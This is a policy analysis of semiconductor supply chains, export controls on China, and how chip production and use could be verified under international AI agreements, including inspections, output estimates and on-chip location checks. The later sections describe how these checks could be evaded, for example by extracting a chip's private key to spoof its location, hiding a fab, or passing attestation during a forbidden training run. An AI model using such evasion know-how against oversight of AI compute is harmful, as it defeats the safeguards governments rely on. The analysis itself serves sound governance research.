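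Unlike South Korea, the European Union is stronger in chipmaking equipment than in making chips. It has ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, but makes under 10% of the world's chips, according to TNW. Intel's Irish fab is the only one in the EU that uses EUV for volume production. Intel cancelled a €30 billion project in Magdeburg in 2025 for lack of demand, even though Germany had offered about €10 billion in subsidies. The European Commission proposed a second Chips Act in June 2026, but subsidies will not be enough if European companies do not order advanced chips.

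India is starting with older technology. In 2024 its government approved a fab in Dholera, Gujarat, by Tata Electronics and the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip. The fab is planned to cost about $11 billion and produce 50,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 nm to 110 nm. A 28 nm chip has roughly a tenth as many transistors per square millimetre as one made on TSMC's 5 nm node, so the fab will be able to make chips for cars and appliances but not competitive AI chips. India also has many chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies. The country could probably host an advanced fab in the 2030s if a company like TSMC or Samsung built one, but it is decades from an independent supply.

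Russia is trying to build its own scanners because sanctions stop it from buying any. In 2025 a centre in Zelenograd, near Moscow, completed a 350 nm machine with a Belarusian partner. Leading chipmakers used 350 nm processes in the mid-1990s. The centre planned a 130 nm machine next.

Russia's Institute for Physics of Microstructures has a much more ambitious plan to skip immersion DUV and build EUV scanners with a wavelength of 11.2 nm, using xenon instead of tin to avoid dirtying the mirrors. Its roadmap includes a 40 nm machine that processes about five wafers an hour by 2028, a 28 nm machine by 2032, and one for chips finer than 10 nm by 2036. These dates are not credible. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial production, even with the best suppliers in the world. Russia would also have to develop its own mirrors, because ASML's would not work well at 11.2 nm,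 and it has few customers to pay for the effort.

The Gulf states have money and cheap energy but almost no chip industry. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, but the company's fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A Gulf government could pay TSMC or Samsung to build a fab, if the United States allowed it. Like TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, it would rely on foreign engineers and machines.

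### A small 7 nm line

A government that wanted a modest number of AI chips at any price could use immersion DUV and multipatterning, as SMIC does. It would not need a $20 billion fab. New immersion scanners cost about $90 million each, according to TNW, and chipmakers sell old ones when they upgrade.

One scanner could be enough. At 1.05 million exposures a year and 60 exposures per wafer, as in the earlier examples, it could process 17,500 wafers a year. Suppose the line finishes only 12,000 and makes dies like those in Huawei's Ascend 950, of which 145 fit on a wafer. If 10% of the dies worked, the line would produce 174,000 good dies a year, enough for 87,000 two-die chips, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half the computing power at Horinger.

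Many states could afford the line. If it cost $5 billion (an invented figure) and ran for five years, the investment would be about $11,500 per chip, before memory, packaging and running costs. By comparison, Huawei's 950DT sells for around $20,000.

Know-how is a harder problem than money. A small production line needs nearly every type of machine a large one does, and a wafer passes through hundreds of steps, any of which can ruin it. Only TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC are known to have developed a 7 nm-class logic process and used it in volume. Even UMC and GlobalFoundries gave up before they got that far. Older scanners make the job harder because they align layers less accurately. The line would also need a steady supply of fresh photoresist and spare parts.

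A country with no experience of advanced chipmaking would therefore need a partner. SMIC has reportedly licensed its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, so a Chinese company could in principle transfer one abroad. With that kind of help, a state such as Russia might have a small production line within about five years. But China would have to give up scarce engineers and machines, and it could more easily sell finished chips. Without help from an experienced chipmaker, a 7 nm line seems out of reach for India, Russia or the Gulf states before the late 2030s, even with second-hand machines.

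### Technologies that could replace ASML's

**xLight**, an American start-up, wants to replace the tin plasma in ASML's scanners with a particle accelerator. AI Futures Project describes a free-electron laser that would make EUV light and pipe it to the scanners in a fab. The accelerator sends a beam of electrons through a row of magnets that make it wiggle and emit light. As in the Tsinghua scheme, bunching the electrons makes the light far brighter, but here the light they emit bunches them.

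Research laboratories have produced EUV light this way for about two decades. xLight still has to show that a machine can deliver enough average power, run almost without interruption and feed several scanners at once. In December 2025 the US government offered the company up to $150 million, and xLight aimed to expose its first wafers by 2028. If xLight succeeds, it would make ASML's machines more productive and give the United States control of another important part. ASML would keep its monopoly, because the fab would still need its stages and Zeiss's mirrors.

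**Substrate**, in San Francisco, is trying to replace the whole scanner. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, whose wavelength is shorter than that of EUV light. In October 2025 the company published images of features about 12 nm wide, comparable to what high-NA EUV can print, and said it wanted to be making chips in its own fabs by 2028. It has yet to show publicly that it can do the harder work of aligning dozens of layers, exposing wafers quickly and making working processors.

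IBM worked on X-ray lithography through the 1980s and into the 1990s and made working chips with it, but never adopted it for volume production. One reason was that IBM's X-ray masks had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while an ordinary scanner shrinks both the pattern and any mask errors fourfold. Substrate has said little about how its X-ray system works, so it is hard to judge whether it has avoided this problem. AI Futures Project calls Substrate's effort more speculative than xLight's, which seems right. Volume production before the mid-2030s would be surprising.

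**Canon's nanoimprint** machines put droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, press a patterned mask into them like a stamp, and harden the resist with ultraviolet light. Because they don't project an image, they need neither an EUV source nor Zeiss's mirrors. Canon began selling a model for advanced chips in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the 5 nm node. Canon delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia has tested the technology for years.

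Nanoimprint's weakness is that the mask touches the wafer. A speck of dust between them can damage the mask, which then prints the same defect on every die until the damage is found. Masks also wear out, and pressing them into place makes it harder to line up one layer with the next. Memory chips tolerate these faults better than processors do, because designers can include spare rows of cells. No company is known to make advanced processors in volume with nanoimprint, so Canon has yet to show that it can produce enough working chips. But nanoimprint is further along than X-ray lithography, since customers already have machines to test. If it succeeds, it will probably reach memory factories first.

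## Whether export controls slow or speed independent production

Japan and South Korea can buy ASML's best scanners, so they have little reason to build their own. Export controls stop China from buying them, and it is spending heavily on replacements. The controls may be speeding up the independent chip industry that the United States wants to prevent. But they also deny Chinese engineers machines, parts and experience, which should slow that industry.

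Export controls can reduce the number of advanced chips China makes without delaying its independence from foreign suppliers. If ASML had delivered the EUV scanner that SMIC was due to receive in 2019, SMIC would probably be making better chips today, but it would depend on a Dutch machine and Dutch parts to make them.

### The rules

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from late 2024, dates the modern controls to April 2018, when the United States stopped sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The main steps since then are:

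| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Netherlands, under US pressure, cancels the licence for SMIC's EUV scanner |
| December 2020 | The United States stops SMIC buying American equipment that only processes of 10 nm and below need |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China, and stops Americans from helping advanced Chinese fabs |
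| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict advanced tools, and the United States tightens its chip rule |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the United States |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM |
| January 2026 | The United States starts to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case |

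The equipment rules have a large gap. Only the most advanced immersion scanners are off limits to all of China, according to TrendForce. Governments restrict older ones only for named companies, so most Chinese fabs can still buy them.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would close this gap by banning sales of immersion scanners to anyone in China. It would also put tighter limits on SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their toolmakers (Tom's Hardware). The original bill would have banned ASML from servicing these companies' machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened this, so ASML would need US permission instead.

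In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A week earlier, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the United States not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

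### The two arguments

The case that controls delay independence has four premises:

1. Chinese fabs and toolmakers depend on foreign machines, parts and advice that they cannot yet replace.
2. The controls stop much of this help from reaching them.
3. Without it, fabs get less practice with advanced processes and toolmakers build worse machines.
4. China was already trying hard to replace foreign suppliers, so the controls add little to its effort.

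The case that controls hasten independence also has four:

1. Chinese fabs that can buy foreign tools will usually do so, because the foreign tools are better.
2. Toolmakers improve by selling machines to fabs and fixing what goes wrong.
3. Controls, or the fear of them, push fabs to buy inferior domestic tools and the government to pay for them.
4. The additional customers and money help toolmakers more than the loss of foreign parts and advice hurts them.

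An export ban can let a domestic toolmaker charge much more for its machines. Suppose a Chinese scanner does a third of the work of an ASML immersion machine that costs $90 million. A fab that can buy either should pay at most $30 million for the Chinese one, and less if it ruins more wafers. If a ban stops the fab from buying ASML's machine, it might pay $90 million or more for the Chinese one.

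Both sides could accept that the controls set Chinese fabs back somewhat and bring Chinese toolmakers more customers. They disagree about how hard China would have tried without the controls, and about whether a toolmaker needs customers more than foreign parts. If controls speed up independence, sales of Chinese tools should have grown faster after the controls began, especially for the most tightly restricted types. Chinese toolmakers should instead have slowed down after losing foreign parts and advice if controls delay independence, and they should be doing at least as well with unrestricted tools as with restricted ones.

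### Domestic tools before and after 2022

China decided to replace foreign chipmaking tools well before the October 2022 export controls. CSIS quotes a September 2015 government roadmap that called for Chinese immersion scanners before 2025 and Chinese EUV scanners before 2030. The toolmaker NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

The ZTE ban still made a difference. According to CSIS, Chinese leaders used it to justify pursuing self-reliance more aggressively, and the central government then told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, a project that occupied more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones. A control can therefore change what companies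 do years before it applies to them, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult.

CSIS also added up research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. The total grew extremely fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation is that the early controls made China want domestic tools more but still let its toolmakers buy American parts and hire American experts. The 2022 and 2023 rules took away much of that help, when the government and the fabs already wanted domestic tools about as much as they could. CSIS considers this explanation plausible but unproven. Fabs may instead have needed fewer domestic tools for a while because they were stockpiling foreign ones.

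More recent figures fit the delay case less well. CSIS estimated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, and the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15%. By 2025 the share was 35%, according to China's industry association. The association has an interest in reporting progress, but company accounts also show fast growth. NAURA's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was more than four times its revenue for all of 2020, according to James.

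Stockpiling explains only a small part of this increase. Chinese fabs spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024 and less in 2025. Suppose that in 2024 they bought $45 billion of foreign tools and $5 billion of domestic ones, a domestic share of 10%. If foreign purchases then fell to $30 billion and domestic sales stayed the same, the domestic share would rise to 14%. To reach 35%, domestic sales would have to more than triple, to about $16 billion.

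China's progress across different tools does not fit the claim that export controls are its main cause. Lithography has some of the tightest restrictions, yet Chinese companies have a much smaller share there than in etching or deposition. Bernstein found that a technology's complexity predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls. China also came to dominate equipment for making solar cells without any US controls. This shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without controls, but solar equipment is much simpler, so the example does not show that China would have done so as quickly in chipmaking.

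The controls have probably sped up China's progress in etching and deposition tools, where local companies were already good enough to benefit from more customers. The government would have supported these companies anyway, but YMTC's behaviour suggests that fabs would have been slower to buy from them without the controls.

### SMIC and the domestic scanner

SMIC's trial of a Chinese immersion scanner is the clearest sign that export controls have changed a fab's behaviour. Chinese fabs were still avoiding domestic scanners in 2023. By 2025 SMIC could no longer freely buy the ASML machines best suited to 7 nm chips, and it risked losing service for those it already had. James argues in *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* that every domestic scanner tested at SMIC makes the next round of controls less decisive.

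The same scanner also supports the case that export controls slow independent production. A shortage of Japanese parts limits how many scanners are built more than a lack of customers does, so a further ban on ASML's sales would do little to increase that number over the next year or two. Stricter controls on Japanese parts could reduce it.

The effect of an export control depends on what it covers. A ban on finished scanners gives Chinese toolmakers more customers, while a ban on parts and advice makes their machines harder to build. The rules before October 2022 mostly banned finished scanners but not parts and advice, which was probably the worst combination for a government that wanted to delay independent Chinese production.

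The delay in chip production is easier to see than the delay in toolmaking. SemiAnalysis thinks the controls, despite their gaps, slowed China and left it about five years behind in advanced logic. That lag is weak evidence of a slowdown, because SMIC was already about two generations behind before the controls. SMIC has stayed at 7 nm since 2021, while TSMC has used EUV to move to 3 nm and beyond, which is stronger evidence that the controls slowed China.

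### ASML's sales to China

ASML's sales to China rose for years, when they should have fallen if controls were cutting China off or domestic scanners were replacing ASML's. In January 2023 the company expected to sell about €2.2 billion to China that year, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese companies then rushed to buy scanners before the Dutch restrictions began, and imports of Dutch machines from January to July were 65% higher than a year earlier.

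| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2023, as ASML forecast in January | 14% |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 24% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| 2025 as a whole | 33% |
| 2026, as ASML expected in October | About 20% |

The quarterly figures for 2023 come from Tom's Hardware, the full-year figures for 2024 and 2025 from James, and the figure for the third quarter of 2025 from TNW. Some are shares of machine sales only, and others are shares of total sales, which include servicing.

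ASML's sales to China have recently fallen less sharply than China's share of its sales, because its sales to everyone else have grown so fast. Its total sales rose from €7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €11.7 billion a year later, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). If China's share in the later quarter was the 20% that ASML expects for the year, that share halved while sales to China fell by about a quarter, from about €3.2 billion to €2.3 billion.

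ASML's July forecast of €43–45 billion in sales for 2026 implies about €9 billion from China, roughly four times what it had expected from China for 2023. After several rounds of controls, China is still buying far more from ASML than it did before the Dutch restrictions.

Stockpiling accounts for much of the rise and some of the fall. According to CSIS, ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the tools they already had. Domestic scanners can't explain much of the fall, since China still makes so few. The stockpile also delays any effect of the controls, because a fab with uninstalled ASML scanners can keep expanding for a year or two after a ban without becoming more independent.

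ASML's executives support part of the case that controls hasten independence. In October 2026, finance chief Roger Dassen said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet saying that Chinese scanner makers have made little progress and lack motivation. The two statements are consistent if Chinese companies are making little effort because they can still buy from ASML. But both men have billions of euros in sales to protect, and the scale of China's EUV programme does not suggest a lack of motivation.

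Dassen's prediction is more persuasive for fabs that make older chips. These fabs can still buy immersion scanners from ASML, so they have had little reason to try a Chinese one. A countrywide ban would make them potential customers for Chinese scanners, and an early scanner is more likely to be useful for 28 nm chips than for 7 nm ones. This would matter most from about 2028, if the Chinese manufacturer can get enough parts by then.

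### Selling Nvidia chips to China

A similar argument holds that selling finished Nvidia chips to China keeps it dependent on them. Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei or to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. Huawei then earns less and gets less help finding faults in its software.

Chinese companies prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia complied by blowing fuses on its A100 chips to slow the connections, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 was a similarly modified H100. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before the United States closed this loophole, though some of those chips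 were not for AI.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 loosened export controls more deliberately. It let Nvidia ship China up to half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and the chips had to pass through a US laboratory so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that this would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026.

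However, the Chinese government did not let companies buy freely. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved imports selectively, sometimes required buyers to take Chinese chips as well in a 70:30 ratio, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they needed them. They conclude that H200s would be a "temporary bridge" while Chinese production grew, and that the sales did not seem to be changing China's plans. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the licences, according to Faisal, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills before Congress, would ban sales of the faster Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

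Nvidia's sales to China probably have little effect on Chinese self-sufficiency now. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it rarely loses an order to an imported H200. That could change around 2028, if Chinese-made memory becomes plentiful and Huawei has to compete for customers. Even then, the Chinese government could protect Huawei by restricting imports again. In the meantime, each chip Nvidia sells to China adds to the country's computing power.

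### Denying chips and counting them

ASML knows how many scanners it has shipped, and TSMC knows how many dies it has made. Inspectors under an agreement could count chips much more easily at companies like these than by searching for them afterwards. But when the United States uses the same companies to deny China chips, it gives China a reason to replace them. If a Chinese fab succeeds, inspectors can no longer check its output against foreign sales records.

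Export controls may also make Chinese production harder to track. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal its yields and capacity, and suggests that the United States might not learn of major advances until one or two years after they happen.

If inspectors counted chips without withholding any, China would have less reason to seek other suppliers, but it might still have some. Tang and Tran warn that attaching monitoring conditions to chip sales can raise fears of foreign espionage and push buyers towards domestic suppliers. They think each new condition may shorten the time that American companies keep their influence over Chinese AI.

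An agreement could instead promise China a steady supply of chips or scanners in exchange for inspections. China would have to trust governments that have already cancelled one EUV licence, and the United States would have to accept a smaller lead in computing power. The offer would be worth most to China in the next few years, and less as Chinese scanners improved.

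## What a second chip industry would do to chip accounting

If China gets no such offer, or refuses it, it may eventually have a chip industry that foreign governments cannot stop. Counting its chips would then depend mostly on whether China let inspectors into its plants. The table compares four ways chip production could develop under an agreement. In all four, inspectors would also have to estimate how many chips existed before the agreement began.

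| Situation | What inspectors count directly | What they have to estimate | Who could stop supply after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stays concentrated | Nearly all new processors and HBM | China's small domestic output, unless China admits inspectors | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea |
| China becomes independent and admits inspectors | Production in both industries | Yield, within narrow limits | For Chinese plants, only China |
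| China becomes independent and refuses inspectors | Production outside China | All Chinese production | For Chinese plants, only China |
| Several states produce | Production in states that admit inspectors | Production everywhere else | The toolmakers' governments, for plants that still need foreign machines |

Inspectors who visited only plants outside China would already miss the chips Huawei can make without foreign dies or memory. In 2026 those could amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. That gap would be tolerable in an agreement meant to keep two countries roughly level, but not in one with a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. A strict agreement therefore needs China's consent today, and a loose one would need it too if China's chip industry became large.

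If several states produce chips, the difficulty of counting them depends largely on where those states get their machines. A new Japanese plant with ASML scanners adds a site to inspect, but inspectors can still check its equipment against ASML's records. It would be a bigger problem if China made its own chipmaking machines and sold them abroad. The MIRI draft would normally deny chips and equipment to countries outside the agreement, which works only if those countries can't buy them elsewhere.

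### If China admits inspectors

A second, independent chip industry would not by itself prevent chip accounting. Inspectors count wafers, memory stacks and finished packages inside the plant, so the count does not depend on who built the lithography scanners.

Inspectors would have more plants to visit. In China these would include the fabs of SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and XMC, and the packaging plants of Tongfu and JCET. That might add a dozen or more sites to the fewer than 20 fabs that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. That many sites would be manageable, since the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

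Low yields would cause more trouble. In the earlier wafer example, inspectors knew the yield to within 2 percentage points, which left 3.3% of the output in doubt at a 60% yield. At a 25% yield, the same 2 points would leave 8% in doubt, and the plant would scrap three dies for every one it kept. Inspectors would have to rely more on counting memory and packages, and on watching the scrap being destroyed.

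Inspectors would also lose an outside check. ASML can tell them how many scanners a Chinese fab ought to have, but it has no records of machines from Shanghai Aishengna. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese toolmakers as well as the chipmakers, to count scanners as they left the factory.

If the United States and China each had an independent chip industry open to inspection, they would be on more equal terms than they are with today's supply chain. If the United States broke an agreement now, China could not respond by cutting off its access to TSMC or ASML. With separate industries, neither country could stop the other's production, and each would have to rely on inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. China might find that easier to accept than an agreement in which only its own supply was at risk.

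### If a member breaks the agreement

A country that has admitted inspectors can later expel them. Article XV of the MIRI draft would require a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on developing nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

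Foreign suppliers could at least run down a departing country's chip production by cutting off supplies, but its stock of chips would shrink slowly. Suppose a country adds 1 million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts five years, so it has 5 million in use. Even if a complete cutoff stopped it adding any more, it would still have 4 million after one year and 2 million after three. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 2 million H100s would pass the MIRI draft's training limit in less than ten minutes.

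Cutting off supply is thus a much stronger response to a slow build-up than to a sudden violation. Losing the ability to do so matters most if dangerous AI would take years of growing computing power to develop, and matters little if the chips a country already has are enough. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's council cap annual chip production, partly to limit what a country could do after leaving. The cap would be more important if China's chip industry were independent, because outsiders could not slow its production later.

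Other responses would remain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or physical attacks. Each is either easier to endure than losing the chip supply or much more dangerous for both sides.

### Estimating what a closed industry makes

If China refused inspectors, outsiders would have to estimate its chip production. The basic estimate is the number of advanced wafers multiplied by the share that carry AI dies, the number of dies per wafer and the yield.

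Anyone who takes a chip apart can measure the die and calculate how many fit on a wafer. It is much harder to find out how many wafers are made, what share of them carry AI dies, and what share of those dies work. Estimates of China's advanced capacity around the start of 2026 run from under 20,000 wafers a month to 45,000. Suppose outsiders also know only that each of the two shares is between 25% and 50% (an invented range). The highest estimate of output would then be about nine times the lowest (2.25 × 2 × 2).

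Epoch AI avoids much of this uncertainty by estimating Huawei's chip output from its memory supply. Until recently, most of that memory came from South Korea, where analysts could trace shipments. The method will become less useful once Chinese memory is plentiful, because the amount of memory will no longer determine how many chips Huawei can make.

The other kinds of evidence each have gaps:

- **Tool purchases** set an upper limit, but a loose one. In 2024 alone, Chinese companies bought several times as many immersion scanners as the country's 7 nm production seems to need.
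- **Photoresist** is a better guide to current production, because fabs cannot stockpile it for long. But fabs use the same kind of resist for older chips. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether any raw material is specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.
- **Satellite images** can show a fab being built, and electricity use can show that it is running. Neither reveals the process node, and SMIC can make 14 nm and 7 nm chips on mostly the same machines.
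- **Teardowns** identify the maker of each part and the density of the transistors. They give no idea of how many chips exist, and they require someone to obtain a chip.
- **Company reports** seldom answer the right question. SMIC, for example, publishes its total capacity but not its yields.

Even for a single site, the Horinger study's 90% range was wide, with the top almost four times the bottom. A fab would be harder to assess, because its heat and power use are weak evidence of what it is making.

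Published estimates of Huawei's total output in 2026 are closer together. McGuire's central case is about 630,000 H100-equivalents and the generous case is about 1.26 million. Epoch AI estimates 880,000, which exceeds McGuire's central case by about 250,000, or about three Horingers.

Part of this spread is forecasting error, because McGuire published before the year began. Intelligence agencies may also make better estimates than researchers who use public sources. But estimates can agree and still be wrong, because analysts borrow inputs from one another. They also rely on foreign sales records that an independent industry would not generate.

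A reasonable guess is that outsiders can now estimate China's annual chip output to within about a third either way. That is accurate enough to tell whether China has a tenth of America's computing power or half of it, but not to enforce a low limit. The absolute error would also grow with the industry. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030, an error of a third would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what Huawei makes now.

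Estimates this rough would rarely prove a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Most of these steps need the suspected country's cooperation. A government that had refused inspectors from the start would probably not cooperate, so its rivals would have to accept the uncertainty or act without proof.

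### Could a whole fab stay secret?

A secret fab is a different problem from a known fab that is closed to outsiders, because outsiders would not know there was any output to estimate. A country could have a secret fab even if it opened all its declared plants.

A second chip industry would be very hard to hide. An advanced fab is a large building that takes years to equip. Even a small production line needs many kinds of specialised machines, regular deliveries of fresh chemicals, and experienced engineers, whose absence from other work might be noticeable. Scher and colleagues point out that even a carefully divided state project involves many people, any of whom might talk. The chips would also need data centres, and intelligence agencies could probably find the biggest ones.

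Scher and Thiergart propose that agencies track financial flows and the relevant experts, estimating that there are hundreds to thousands of such experts across frontier AI, chip design and chipmaking. That estimate now seems too low, since China's EUV programme alone reportedly has more than 3,000 researchers. Tracking every expert will become less practical as Chinese companies train more engineers.

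Reuters described the Shenzhen EUV laboratory's prototype less than a year after engineers finished it, which is some evidence of how long such secrets last. A working fab would probably be harder to hide because it would involve far more people and deliveries. Still, the public hears only about the secret projects that leak, so one exposed laboratory is weak evidence of how many others exist.

Much of the argument that a fab would be hard to keep secret depends on its need for foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels. Scher and Thiergart think tracking key equipment such as EUV scanners could probably prevent covert production for years, unless another way of making the chips became viable. SMIC's 7 nm process is already a viable alternative, and a line that ran it with only Chinese equipment and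 materials would leave no foreign records. Scher and Thiergart also worry that very capable AI could help a country find new production methods.

Harack and colleagues see reason for optimism even without foreign records, because a country has limited money and skilled people, and the more it puts into known chip production, the less it has for secret production. This limit helps most while the industry is small and short of engineers. If China were making 15 million H100-equivalents a year, a secret effort only 5% as large would add 750,000, almost as much as Huawei's whole output in 2026. Outsiders would also need a good estimate of the country's total resources, which is harder to get when all the suppliers are domestic.

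A wholly secret advanced fab therefore seems very unlikely before the mid-2030s. Until then, China will probably be short of good domestic scanners and experienced engineers, and its known fabs will need all of them. After that, a small secret line would become more plausible than a large one. The small 7 nm line described earlier would make about 44,000 H100-equivalents a year, which would hardly affect the balance between two great powers but would far exceed what the MIRI draft allows. For most agreements, the more likely problem is a known Chinese plant whose output outsiders misjudge.

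### What the main proposals assume about China

Scher and colleagues want to prevent an unmonitored chip industry from forming. Their draft agreement would halt production at plants that inspectors cannot track and require members to monitor or ban research that advances AI chip manufacturing. If China signed today, it would accept limits on its efforts to catch up while TSMC is still far ahead. In return, it would help lead the agreement, with the same veto as the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

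They also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring and smuggling controls prove infeasible. Inspectors would still have to check that chip plants had closed or were making something else, so a ban would need China's consent, just as counting does.

Scher and Thiergart likewise assume strong political will on both sides. In one of their hypothetical futures, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China does most of the checking. They suggest tightening export controls early so that fewer governments have to take part in an agreement, but note that this might accelerate China's own chip supply, which would make China's participation more important.

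The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues considers any two states, one proving its compliance and the other checking it. The researchers make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread across many sites, but they do not assume a second chip industry. They mention in a footnote that secret production would make a count of known chips misleading, and they leave supply-chain monitoring largely to other work. Their general argument still applies to a closed Chinese industry. A state can easily show inspectors a plant that exists but can hardly prove that it has no others, and the researchers conclude that satellites and spying cannot verify AI regulation without the cooperation of the state being checked.

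The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from the computers instead of the factories. One of its goals is to establish that no country has large undeclared clusters, which is the same task whether the chips came from TSMC or SMIC. It covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it could tolerate small leaks that would make the MIRI draft fail. It treats China's participation, like that of any state with many AI chips, as something other governments may have to secure. One of its suggestions is to use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. That could work on a country that must import its chips, but much less well on one that makes its own.

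## Controls built into chips when some chips are made elsewhere

Counting chips shows how many a country has, but not what it does with them. To help with this, chip designers could add on-chip governance mechanisms, which are features that report or limit where or how people use a chip. This is easiest while a few companies design nearly all AI chips. If China made large numbers of its own AI chips, those chips would lack any mechanism that only Nvidia and its American rivals had adopted.

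### Location by signal delay

The time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A location check would work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time the answer took.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

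Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond a signal takes to reach it and return. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer.

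Real networks add their own delays. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports location checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

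The check fails if someone extracts the private key. A cheap computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. IAPS adds that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using delay checks as a first screen and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

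Nvidia already offers a version of this at no cost. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for chip owners, which Wccftech reported would show which country a chip was in. Installing the service was voluntary at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they could prove their chips' location to US auditors. It covers over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia has not given a start date or a penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News.

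It is unclear how much the service relies on signal delay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it does, but Nvidia's technical introduction does not mention it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own TPU chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

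### Signed reports

A chip can also use its private key to sign other information, such as measurements of its firmware and settings. Nvidia says that in Fleet Intelligence, software on the server collects these measurements, the chip signs them, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Owners can run the check daily or on demand. The check works on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on older ones such as the H100.

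A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not what the chip is computing. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists fields such as the driver version, the firmware version and whether the measurements match, and a chip could pass on all of them during a forbidden training run.

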